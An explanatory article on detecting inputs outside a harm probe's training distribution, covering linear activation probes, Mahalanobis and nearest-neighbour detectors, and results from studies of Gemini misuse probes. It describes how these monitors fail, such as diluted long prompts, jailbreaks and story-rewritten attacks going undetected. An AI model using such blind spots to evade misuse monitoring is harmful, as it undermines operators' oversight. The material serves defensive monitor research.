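# Detecting Inputs Outside a Harm Probe's Training Distribution

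## Why a harm probe can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs

A harm probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads a large language model's internal activations and scores a request or conversation for harmful or misuse-related content. Probes are attractive as monitors because they add very little computation, since the language model already produces the activations as it processes the text. The usual alternative is a guard model, a whole language model fine-tuned or prompted to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that running a comparably capable model as a monitor on every request could double the cost of serving. Their work at Google DeepMind informed the misuse probes that Google has put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

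A harm probe is trained on a set of labeled harmful and harmless requests that never exactly matches live traffic. An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same population as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. The probe still returns a number between 0 and 1 for an OOD input, often close to 0 or 1, and that number doesn't show that the input was unfamiliar. OOD detection is the attempt to identify such inputs.

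### From activation to decision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token it computes a vector of numbers, usually several thousand long. That vector is the activation, written h. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a constant b, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

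p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training chooses w and b so that p is high on the harmful examples and low on the benign ones. The vector w is a direction, and p depends only on how far h lies along it. A request has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the designer also needs a pooling rule: take the last token, average over all tokens, or take the highest-scoring stretch. This choice matters a great deal on long prompts.

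The probe flags an input when p exceeds a threshold. A common way to set the threshold is to choose an acceptable false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless requests flagged, and then find the threshold that gives this rate on a held-out set of benign examples. With 1,000 benign examples and a target of 1%, the threshold falls between the tenth- and eleventh-highest benign scores. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the probe flags at that threshold, and the two rates together make up the operating point. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) uses recall at a 1% FPR as the strict setting at which a deployed monitor runs. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

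AUROC summarises a probe's performance without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, raising every score by the same amount would leave it unchanged, but could increase the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold from 1% to 50%.

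In a toy example, each activation is two numbers. Benign training examples centre on (−2, 0) and harmful ones on (2, 0), and both classes have a standard deviation of 1 on the first axis and 0.5 on the second. The probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so a typical benign input scores sigmoid(−2) = 0.12 and a typical harmful one scores 0.88. If both classes are normally distributed, the probe does well on standard metrics, with an AUROC of 0.998 and 95% recall at a threshold of 0.58, where the false-positive rate is 1%.

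### How traffic departs from the training set

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose a provider trains its probe only on English text and then opens its service in Indonesia. A request for a phishing email is just as harmful in Indonesian as in English, but the probe's training set had no Indonesian examples.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between activations and correct labels, which makes a previously correct decision rule wrong. A policy change can cause it. For example, if a provider used to allow working exploit code for old, patched vulnerabilities but now counts it as misuse, a request for such code has the same activation as before but a new correct label. Updating the underlying language model can have a similar effect, since the new version may compute different activations for the same text, and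 the old w may then no longer separate harmful from harmless inputs.

OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. If the training set consists of short chat requests, a prompt containing thousands of lines of server log and the question "why does this crash?" is far OOD, because neither class contains anything similar. A benign security question is near OOD. Kramár and colleagues give the example "Explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited the Apache Struts vulnerability", which shares its topic and much of its vocabulary with real attack requests.

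Near OOD inputs can cause more errors than the name suggests. In the toy example, suppose students from a security course start using the service. Their questions are harmless, and their activations centre on (1, 0) with the usual spread. At the threshold of 0.58, the probe flags 75% of these questions, compared with 1% of the benign training population. Yet the AUROC between the students' questions and the harmful class is still 0.76, which looks mediocre but not catastrophic.

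The same case is covariate shift at the level of text, because no text's label has changed, but concept shift at the level of activations. In training, with the classes equally common, about 98 in 100 examples at (1, 0) were harmful. Once many of the inputs come from students, most inputs at that point are benign. Because the probe works on activations, it faces concept shift, the harder problem, whenever the layer it reads does not separate two kinds of request.

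### Why the score gives no warning

A probe's confidence is the distance between p and 0.5. The formula for p does not ensure that an unfamiliar input gets a value near 0.5.

In the toy example, the input (−2, 10) lies 20 standard deviations from anything in training on the second axis. The probe's weight on that axis is zero, so the score is sigmoid(−2) = 0.12, the same as for a typical benign input. The input (8, 0) lies six standard deviations beyond the centre of the harmful class and ten from the centre of the benign one. Its score is sigmoid(8) = 0.9997, higher than the score of almost any harmful training example. Moving an input away from the training data along w makes its score more extreme, while moving it perpendicular to w doesn't change the score. A real activation has thousands of dimensions and a linear probe measures only one direction, so an input can differ from the training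 data in many ways that don't affect its score.

A better fit does not help. With plenty of data from these two classes, logistic regression would settle near w = (4, 0), because that weight gives the correct probability of harm for inputs from the training population. The score at (8, 0) would then differ from 1 by about one part in 10^14. This happens because a well-fitted probe's score depends on the ratio of harmful to benign examples at a given point, regardless of how rare both are there. At (−2, 10), each class is roughly 10^87 times rarer than at (−2, 0), but the ratio between them is the same, and so is p.

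*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, shows that a safety classifier can stay confident when its classifications fail. The researchers took classifiers trained on frozen embeddings (vectors that summarise a text, much as an activation does) and perturbed the embeddings by the equivalent of about a one-degree rotation, to simulate a model update. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance, but mean confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of the misclassifications were made with high confidence. An operator monitoring average confidence would have had little sign of the failure. The experiment perturbed vectors and did not test unusual user requests, so it applies to unfamiliar inputs only by analogy.

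### What happens when researchers change the data

Kramár and colleagues ran the most detailed test on a production model, training probes to detect cyber-offensive prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data held short attacks, ordinary short traffic, benign security questions, and both benign and malicious multi-turn conversations. In the test data, the benign traffic came from a different Google product. The test attacks included harmful requests inside very long prompts full of code, conversations that turned malicious only after several turns, known jailbreaks (wrappers meant to slip a harmful request past safeguards), and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The training data contained no long prompts, jailbreaks or rewritten attacks.

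The plain linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks in long prompts. Averaging explains most of this difference. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes about one nine-thousandth of the mean, so the probe in effect scores the surrounding code. The pasted log file is a milder case of the same problem. The probe flagged only 0.5% of benign long prompts, compared with 1.05% of benign short ones, so someone monitoring only false alarms would have concluded that it handled long prompts fairly well.

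The table gives percentage error rates from the same experiment for five probes, four of which were trained only on short prompts and conversations. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. The moving-average probe takes the peak of a running average of a linear probe's token scores. The rolling-window probe takes the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
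|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 0.5 |
| Linear, peak of moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 2.95 | 14.15 | 13.55 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 0.0 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 35.50 | 1.17 |
| Attention over rolling windows | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 1.23 |

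A probe's architecture clearly affects how well it handles unfamiliar inputs. The rolling-window probe handles long prompts without having trained on any, and adding long prompts to the training data achieves much the same result at about 22 times the training cost. But a probe that does well on one kind of input can do badly on another. The moving-average probe looks excellent on attacks but flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Even the better probes missed a third or more of the rewritten attacks. The problem is not limited to probes, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted to act as a guard model, missed 55.41% of the long-prompt attacks. Many of these figures have wide error bars. The best probes beat the linear ones by a statistically significant margin, but the differences among the best are not significant.

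Long prompts break a probe through dilution. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue for a more basic cause, which is that the probe never learned harmfulness. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation at the last layer, each time with one benign dataset and one malicious one. Accuracy on held-out examples from the same two datasets was above 98%. On harmful prompts from two collections absent from training, the classifiers recognised only 0 to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4 to 43.4% of AdvBench, depending on the language model and the training set. Accuracy on Dolly, an unseen benign dataset, stayed between 79 and 95%, so the classifiers mostly labelled unfamiliar inputs as benign.

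To test what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the originals still labeled 63 to 92% of these harmless versions malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions into different sentence structures, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%. The classifiers evidently relied heavily on sentence form. They also relied on vocabulary, with a false-positive rate of 40 to 80% on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words ("How to kill a Python process"). A naive Bayes classifier that only counts short word sequences came close to the probes on the ordinary test, usually with more than 95% accuracy. *The Illusion of Intent* reports an even stronger dependence on words, with AUROC falling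 from 1.0 to below 0.10 after lexical ablation, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed.

The activations may well contain the information the probes failed to extract. When Wang and colleagues asked the same language models directly whether prompts were safe, the models' accuracy was between 96.5 and 100%.

Wang and colleagues used narrow training sets, though, and a classifier trained on one benign dataset and one malicious one can succeed by telling the datasets apart. More varied training data reduces the drop in performance. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets and held out one whole dataset at a time, which David and Fomin report lowered AUROC by 8 to 16 points compared with ordinary cross-validation. David and Fomin held out each of 13 benchmarks in turn in their own experiments, and a plain probe on Llama-3.1-8B still reached an AUROC of about 0.81 on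 HarmBench. AUROC measures ranking, whereas Wang and colleagues measured decisions at a fixed threshold, so part of the gap between the results may come from thresholds that no longer suit the data. David and Fomin also used mainly English datasets, so they did not measure how a probe performs on a new language.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested the benign security question more directly, using pairs of requests on the same topic with similar framing, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. Schwarz trained simple linear probes for five language models on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 ordinary ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. On those pairs, at the unchanged thresholds, the probes caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but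 also blocked 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. This is the same failure as in the toy example of the security students, but in real activations. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83 to 93% of pairs, but no single threshold could reliably separate harmful from harmless requests across all the pairs.

On XSTest, Schwarz's probes blocked at most 1.2% of the safe prompts, against the 40 to 80% that Wang and colleagues found. The two studies differ in training data, pooling and threshold, but the contrast suggests that passing one test of near OOD inputs is weak evidence that a probe will pass another. Other classifiers that Schwarz trained on the same data blocked far fewer harmless requests but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on the matched pairs themselves raised AUROC to at least 0.98 on held-out pairs, so here too the information was in the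 activations. The work is a single-author preprint, and language models wrote the pairs. An automated audit agreed with 94.2% of the labels, and leaving out the disputed pairs changed the results very little.

Probes for related concepts show similar losses. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect high-stakes interactions, where the model's response could have serious real-world consequences. These are not harm probes, because a conversation can be high-stakes without any misuse, such as one with a worried patient. The probes were trained on single synthetic user messages and had AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.996 on held-out messages of the same kind. On Anthropic-HH, a set of 2,984 real multi-turn conversations, every probe's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28, and the highest was 0.774.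 The loss was larger when the test data differed more from the training data. Nearly all of their deception probes stayed above 0.95 on an unseen dataset in the training format, but the best reached only 0.706 on one in a different format.

It is unclear how far the high-stakes result generalises. An earlier attention probe by McKenzie and colleagues, trained on the same source of data with a 70-billion-parameter model, reached about 0.96 on Anthropic-HH, where Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe got 0.755. Bajwa and Poesio suggest model size as the likely reason. But they also cite McKenzie and colleagues' figures for one probe at three model sizes, which run from 0.887 at 8 billion parameters to 0.916 at 70 billion, a difference much too small to explain the gap. Bajwa and Poesio trained on a subsample of 1,500 examples per class and left out the chat template tokens, and choices like these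 could explain some of the rest.

### Unusual, uncertain, wrong

Whether an input is unusual, whether the probe is uncertain about it, and whether the probe is wrong are separate questions, and their answers can easily differ. In the toy example, the input (−2, 10) is very unusual, yet the probe's score of 0.12 is as confident as its score on a typical benign request. The input (0, 0) scores exactly 0.5, the most uncertain score possible, although it lies only two standard deviations from the centre of each class and a large training set would include examples much like it.

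An OOD score measures how unlike the training data an input is, regardless of the probe's output p. Neither number determines whether the probe is wrong, because that depends on the correct label. An engineer's pasted log file can be far from everything in training and still get a low p that happens to be right. The probe can also be wrong on an input that looks ordinary. For example, a student's harmless question can produce the activation (2, 0), at the centre of the harmful class, which the probe wrongly scores 0.88.

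## Estimating how densely the training data covers an activation

One way to build an OOD score is to treat the training activations as samples from a distribution, estimate its density, and flag any input whose activation falls where the density is low. The estimate can use the whole activation, including the many directions a linear probe ignores, so this method can flag an input like (−2, 10) in the toy example.

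The simplest useful estimate is a Gaussian, the multidimensional version of the bell curve. Its centre and spread define the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre in units of the data's spread in each direction. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed using this distance to detect out-of-distribution inputs to neural networks in 2018, and it became popular partly because it doesn't require retraining the network.

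### Building a Mahalanobis detector

The designer first chooses a layer. The layer the probe reads is the obvious candidate, because the aim is to find out whether the probe's input is unfamiliar.

The next step is to pool the tokens' activations into one vector, usually by averaging. Averaging dilutes short harmful passages, as it did for the linear probe, and can also erase a difference completely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every abnormal text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages fall near (0, 0), so no distance computed from them can separate the two groups.

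Their remedy is to write the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions and learn which tokens to weight for each direction. They tested it on a model that summarises news articles, using four kinds of unfamiliar text. Average AUROC rose from 0.884 with averaged tokens to 0.989, and on articles from other news publishers (CNN and the Daily Mail) it rose from 0.690 to 0.975. The experiments cover summarisation and translation, so the size of the gain may not carry over to harmful requests.

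With one vector h per training example, the designer computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ. The covariance is a square table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation is then

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each deviation by the variance in its direction. For the benign class in the toy example, μ is (−2, 0) and the variances are 1 and 0.25, with no correlation, so an activation (x, y) has D² = (x + 2)² + y²/0.25. The inputs (−2, 10) and (8, 0) are both at a Euclidean distance of 10 from the benign mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 20 and 10, because benign activations vary less along the second axis, which makes a deviation of 10 much rarer there.

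Inverting Σ is harder with real activations. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the covariance has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and its inverse doesn't exist unless the training set has more than 4,096 examples. With only slightly more, ordinary new inputs look extreme. If the data were Gaussian and the designer had 5,000 examples, those examples would have an average D² of about 4,095, while new examples from the same population would average about 22,700.

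A common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, which limits the weight of directions with almost no variance. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) adds 0.001 to the covariance of nine standardised features. Another fix is to keep only the directions in which the training data varies most, but this can miss inputs that are unusual only in a discarded direction. In the toy example, keeping one of the two directions means keeping the first axis, on which (−2, 10) sits exactly at the benign mean, so its distance drops from 20 to 0.

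The last step is to set a threshold, using held-out data because of the gap between training and new examples. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead built a small guard model from GPT-2 and set the distance threshold at the 99th percentile of its training examples, which suggests a false-alarm rate of 1%. On test data the detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreak prompts with a precision of 96.8%, which implies about 33 false alarms on the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. Overfitting of Σ is one likely reason for the higher rate, though the test prompts may also have differed from the training prompts in other ways.

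### Why typical distances grow with dimension

Under a Gaussian with d dimensions, the density at an activation is

density = constant × e^(−D²/2)

so ranking inputs by D² is the same as ranking them from most to least dense. At (2, 0), where D² from the benign mean is 16, the benign density is e⁻⁸ times its value at the centre, or about one three-thousandth.

If the Gaussian fits, D² for an ordinary input is the sum of d independent squared deviations that average 1 each, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). In the toy example, only 1% of benign inputs have a distance above 3.03. With 4,096 dimensions, D² averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91, and the 1% threshold is a distance of about 66. A distance of 20 would therefore be extremely large in the toy example but implausibly small with 4,096 dimensions. A distance can be interpreted only by comparing it with held-out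 distances from the same layer and fit.

The detector can also miss a large deviation in one direction because D² includes ordinary deviations in thousands of others. Suppose an input deviates by 10 standard deviations in one direction, as (8, 0) does from the benign mean, and varies as benign inputs do in the other 4,095. Its D² rises by about 100, which is roughly how much D² varies randomly between benign inputs, so the detector would flag only about 11% of such inputs at the 1% threshold. At 20 standard deviations, it would flag about 97%.

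These calculations depend on the Gaussian assumption, which often fails. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested it on image classifiers. If activations were Gaussian, their lengths (the distance of each vector from zero) would cluster tightly around one value. In several strong models, the lengths varied widely within and between classes and correlated with the Mahalanobis distance. Images that produced short vectors got low OOD scores whether or not they were familiar, so the detector could miss even a plain black image. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, one of these models accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in a test set, compared with 31.3% for a similar model whose activations were closer to Gaussian.

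Müller and Hein rescaled every vector to length 1 before fitting, and detection improved consistently across 44 models. But rescaling discards length, which is sometimes the only sign that an input is unusual. In the toy example, (8, 0) and (2, 0) both become (1, 0), so an input far beyond the harmful class becomes identical to a typical harmful one.

### Fitting benign data only, or each class

A detector fitted only to benign data produces a score that doesn't separate harmful inputs from unfamiliar ones. The typical harmful input (2, 0) has a distance of 4 from the benign mean, beyond the threshold of 3.03. The detector would flag about 87% of the harmful class, even though the probe was trained on thousands of similar examples.

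The alternative is to compute one mean per class with a shared covariance, and take the distance to the nearest mean. Lee and colleagues used this form, as did Yang and colleagues, who computed one mean for safe prompts and another for unsafe ones. The table compares the two fits in the toy example.

| Input | Description | Probe score | Distance, benign-only fit | Distance, one fit per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
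| (−2, 10) | Far from both classes on the second axis | 0.12 | 20 | 20 |
| (8, 0) | Far beyond the harmful class | 0.9997 | 10 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | Typical harmful training example | 0.88 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Typical question from a security student | 0.73 | 3 | 1 |

The per-class fit measures only whether the probe has trained on anything similar, so it gives no warning that the probe wrongly flags most of the security students' questions as harmful. With its threshold set to flag 1% of training data, the per-class detector would flag only about 1% of those questions, because their activations fall where harmful training examples are common. A benign-only fit would flag about 55%, but an operator couldn't tell those flags from the ones raised by ordinary attacks.

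A detector can deliberately treat harmful requests as a kind of unusual input. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) proposed using activation distance to reject "strange or harmful requests". They fitted a variant of the Mahalanobis distance to prompts from their helpfulness dataset, then tested whether prompts from their harmlessness dataset, which contained harmful requests, lay further away. The detector was fitted without harmful prompts, so in principle it could catch kinds of harm for which nobody had collected examples. Larger models gave better results, and their middle layers worked best. The highest AUROC, about 0.85, came from a model with 52 billion parameters.

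Adding ten harmful examples raised the 52-billion-parameter model's score to 0.94. It also raised a 13-million-parameter model's score to 0.86, slightly above the larger model's score without them. For catching harmful requests, a few labeled examples apparently help more than a much larger model.

However, harmful inputs don't always lie further from benign data. Saghir fitted benign references for a range of text datasets, using nine numbers that summarise how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer. On held-out hate-speech data, distance from the benign reference had an AUROC of 0.444, so it ranked hateful text as more ordinary than benign text more often than not. A linear classifier trained on the same nine numbers reached 0.644, so the numbers contained useful information.

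The hateful inputs were centred further from the benign mean, as expected, but were more tightly clustered. The average D² of a group is the squared distance to its centre plus a term for the spread around that centre. In 4,096 dimensions, a group centred 10 standard deviations away, but with 5% less variance than the benign data in every direction, would have an average D² of about 3,991. This is below the benign average of 4,096, so the unfamiliar group would look slightly more ordinary than the benign data.

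Saghir found the same reversal on a separately planned test with toxic comments, where AUROC was 0.467. The reversal did not appear for jailbreaks or spam, which the distance ranked correctly on the development data, with AUROCs of about 0.85. The work has a single author, tested language models with at most 4 billion parameters, and used nine summary numbers instead of full activations. It is still a good reason to check whether harmful inputs score higher or lower than benign ones before using a score fitted only to benign data.

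Saghir also found that text length can inflate apparent performance. Another score in the study had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but only 0.530 when the normal and spam messages were of similar length. Length could have helped Yang and colleagues' detector too, since every prompt in its training set was under 100 characters and many jailbreak templates are long. They also trained the guard model with 17,176 auxiliary jailbreak prompts to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Their result is therefore weak evidence about attacks that resemble nothing in training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) also pairs a guard model with a Mahalanobis detector, but tests it on failures absent from training.

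### Relative distances and combined layers

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied how ordinary variation swamps a small difference. They used an image classifier trained on the 100 classes of one dataset and took images from a similar dataset as OOD inputs. The two sets differed clearly in the 120 directions of greatest variance and hardly at all in the rest, but the rest made up much of the total distance. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term:

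relative distance = D² to the nearest class − D² to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data

Directions in which the classes don't differ contribute about equally to both terms and cancel. AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81 in that experiment. The gain was much larger on user requests sorted by intent, where relative distance raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 with a language model that hadn't been trained on the task. After fine-tuning on the task, both versions of the distance scored about 0.98. Harm probes usually use activations from language models that haven't been fine-tuned for the probe's task, so the result without fine-tuning is more relevant to them.

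For a harm probe with two classes, though, the subtraction removes almost all of the distance. In the toy example, the Gaussian fitted to all the data is centred on (0, 0), with variances of 5 and 0.25. The input (−2, 10) is the most unusual in the example. It has a D² of 400 to the benign class and 400.8 to the background, so its relative distance is −0.8. A typical benign input at (−2, 0) has a D² of 0 to the benign class and 0.8 to the background, so its relative distance is also −0.8.

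For any two classes with a shared covariance, the relative distance depends on the activation only through its position along Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, would choose the same direction for the probe. The relative distance can still flag (8, 0), which lies too far along this direction, but it doesn't detect shifts in directions that have no effect on the probe's output. Ren and colleagues used 100 image classes, so their relative distance could depend on up to 99 directions. A designer could keep more than one direction by dividing the probe's training data into many topics or formats.

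Bai and colleagues had no natural classes in their helpfulness data, so as the background they used D² computed from the variances alone, which they subtracted from D² computed with the full covariance. The difference measures how unusual the combination of coordinates is. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, −2) goes against the correlation and scores 72, while (2, 2) follows it and scores about −4. In the toy example the coordinates are uncorrelated, so every input would score zero.

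A detector can also combine distances from several layers. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) describes Lee and colleagues' original detector as a weighted sum of distances over layers, and notes that choosing the best weights requires a validation set of OOD examples. Weights tuned this way can favour the kind of unfamiliar input in that set. *TrustMix* (2026) avoids the tuning by averaging the distances from several intermediate layers equally, and reports a better OOD signal in deeper networks than the last layer gives alone. Equal weighting assumes that the chosen layers are about equally informative.

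### Models that drop the single Gaussian

A single Gaussian fits badly when benign traffic forms several clusters. If half the benign examples are short chats and half are source code, the fitted centre may lie in the empty space between them, and an activation near that centre will get the lowest distance even though it resembles neither kind.

The local outlier factor makes no assumption about the overall shape of the training data. For a new activation, it finds the k nearest training examples and computes a local density, roughly the inverse of the average distance to them. It then divides the average local density of those neighbours by that of the new activation. A value near 1 means the input is about as close to its neighbours as they are to one another. An input 1 unit from its neighbours scores about 10 if they are 0.1 units apart, but about 1 if they are 1 unit apart. The method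 assumes that ordinary distance between activations is meaningful and that the training set has enough examples in each region to estimate a local density.

A normalizing flow is a neural network that reversibly transforms activations into a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The density of an activation is the density of its transformed version, multiplied by a factor for how much the network stretches or compresses space at that point. Flows can represent curved and clustered data, but they need enough data to learn the shape. On Ren and colleagues' image task, a small flow got an AUROC of 0.761, or 0.783 with a background term, which was only slightly better than the Gaussian's 0.75 and worse than the 0.81 of the Gaussian's relative version.

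Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. An OOD score can be the number of features that are active on the new input but never were on the training data, or a Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent. Both scores depend on the dictionary having features for whatever makes the input unusual.

Diffusion models are the most flexible option so far. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained them on one billion activations from Llama models reading web text. Training mixes each activation with random noise and teaches a network to predict the difference between the noise and the activation. The network should predict worst on activations unlike its training data, so its error could serve as an OOD score. Luo and colleagues suggest this as future work but report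 no test of it. Their experiments are about steering a language model's output and finding interpretable features.

This approach would still have two practical problems. A diffusion model trained on web text learns which activations are common on the web, and a log file or an Indonesian request could be common there but absent from the probe's training set, so the designer would need to train or adapt the diffusion model on the probe's own data. The diffusion model can also be larger than the language model it is built for. The largest one for a language model of 1 billion parameters had 3.3 billion, and running it would give up the probe's main advantage, which is that it needs little compute.

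### A comparison on "quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared several of these methods on the same data in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, science, geography, sentiment and other topics. They fitted each detector on easy questions containing four of the Alice-type names, then used it to score hard questions containing new names of both types. The comparison used AUROC to measure how well each detector ranked Bob-type prompts above Alice-type ones.

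The detectors were tested on odd behaviour by the language model rather than errors by a classifier, and no harm probe was involved. The design does resemble deployment in that all the test questions differed from the fitting data in difficulty and names, so a detector had to rank the anomalous prompts above others that were also unfamiliar.

The table gives the average AUROC across datasets. The attribution scores use estimates of how much each attention head affects the answer, rather than raw activations. Johnston and colleagues report the flow and autoencoder results for Llama only.

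| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Normalizing flow | Density | – | 0.581 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
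| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance, independent features | – | 0.729 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance compares well with the more elaborate methods. The local outlier factor beats it by 0.02 to 0.03 on activations, and the flow's density has the worst score in the table. Johnston and colleagues also tried Bai and colleagues' variant in preliminary experiments, but dropped it because it did much worse than the plain distance. The best detector also used the unlabelled test data, looking for directions in which that data varied more than the fitting data. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator could do something similar with a backlog of traffic, but could not use this method to detect the first unusual request when it arrives.

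Results varied widely between datasets, which the overall averages hide. On Llama, the mean AUROC over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the five arithmetic datasets and between 0.41 and 0.53 for the five others. Some of the low figures are uninformative because Llama never learned the faulty rule on a few datasets, so there was no anomaly to detect. The paper's two lists of these datasets differ slightly, but both include the science and hemisphere questions. Llama learned the rule for city populations and for sentiment, yet detection was still close to chance, at 0.494 and 0.528. On Mistral, the figures were 0.909 for populations and 0.488 for sentiment.

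The methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new autoencoder features. No detector did well where the centres of the normal and anomalous activations were very close together relative to their spread. If a layer barely separates an unfamiliar kind of request from a familiar one, a better density model of that layer is unlikely to help. The attribution scores correlated less closely with the others, at 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation scores failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds of score did not improve the results.

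## Measuring distance to individual training examples

A detector can also compare a new activation directly with stored activations from training examples. If none of them is close, the input is probably outside the training distribution. Because the examples are labeled, the detector can also check whether the labels of the closest ones match the probe's prediction.

### The k-nearest-neighbour score

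*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes the usual method, which was developed for image classifiers. The designer stores one activation per training example, scaled to length 1. For a new input, the detector scales its activation the same way, computes the Euclidean distance from it to every stored activation, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the OOD score. It flags the input if that score exceeds a threshold.

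The threshold should come from held-out examples, because the nearest neighbour of a stored example is the example itself, at a distance of zero. If only the nearest neighbour counts (k = 1), one stray training example can make an odd input look familiar, but a large k can make a small, legitimate group of examples look unfamiliar. For example, if the training set has 20 Indonesian requests and k is 50, the fiftieth neighbour of a new Indonesian request is always in another language.

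The k-th distance is closely related to density. If r is the distance to the k-th nearest of n examples, a rough estimate of the density at the new activation is

density ≈ k / (n × volume of a ball of radius r)

so ranking inputs by r is the same as ranking them from most to least dense. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) accordingly describes the method as a way to divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar regions without assuming a shape for either. It therefore gives a high score to an activation in the gap between two clusters of benign examples, which a single Gaussian would rate as typical. There is also no covariance matrix to invert, a step that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) identifies as a source of numerical instability in the Mahalanobis distance.

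The method needs storage and computation for every training example. With 100,000 examples of 4,096 numbers each, at two bytes per number, the activations take up about 0.8 gigabytes. Comparing a new input with all of them takes about 410 million multiplications, which is 100,000 times as many as a linear probe needs but only about 6% of what a language model with 7 billion parameters needs to process one token.

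Weak contrast between distances is harder to fix. Suppose the 4,096 coordinates varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical new input would be about 90.5 from a training example on average and about 87 from the nearest of 10,000. Because this difference is only 4%, a little noise could change which example is nearest. Real activations have correlated coordinates and usually vary in far fewer directions, which improves the contrast but does not eliminate the problem. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) gives this instability as a reason to compress activations from about 4,096 numbers to 256 before searching for neighbours.

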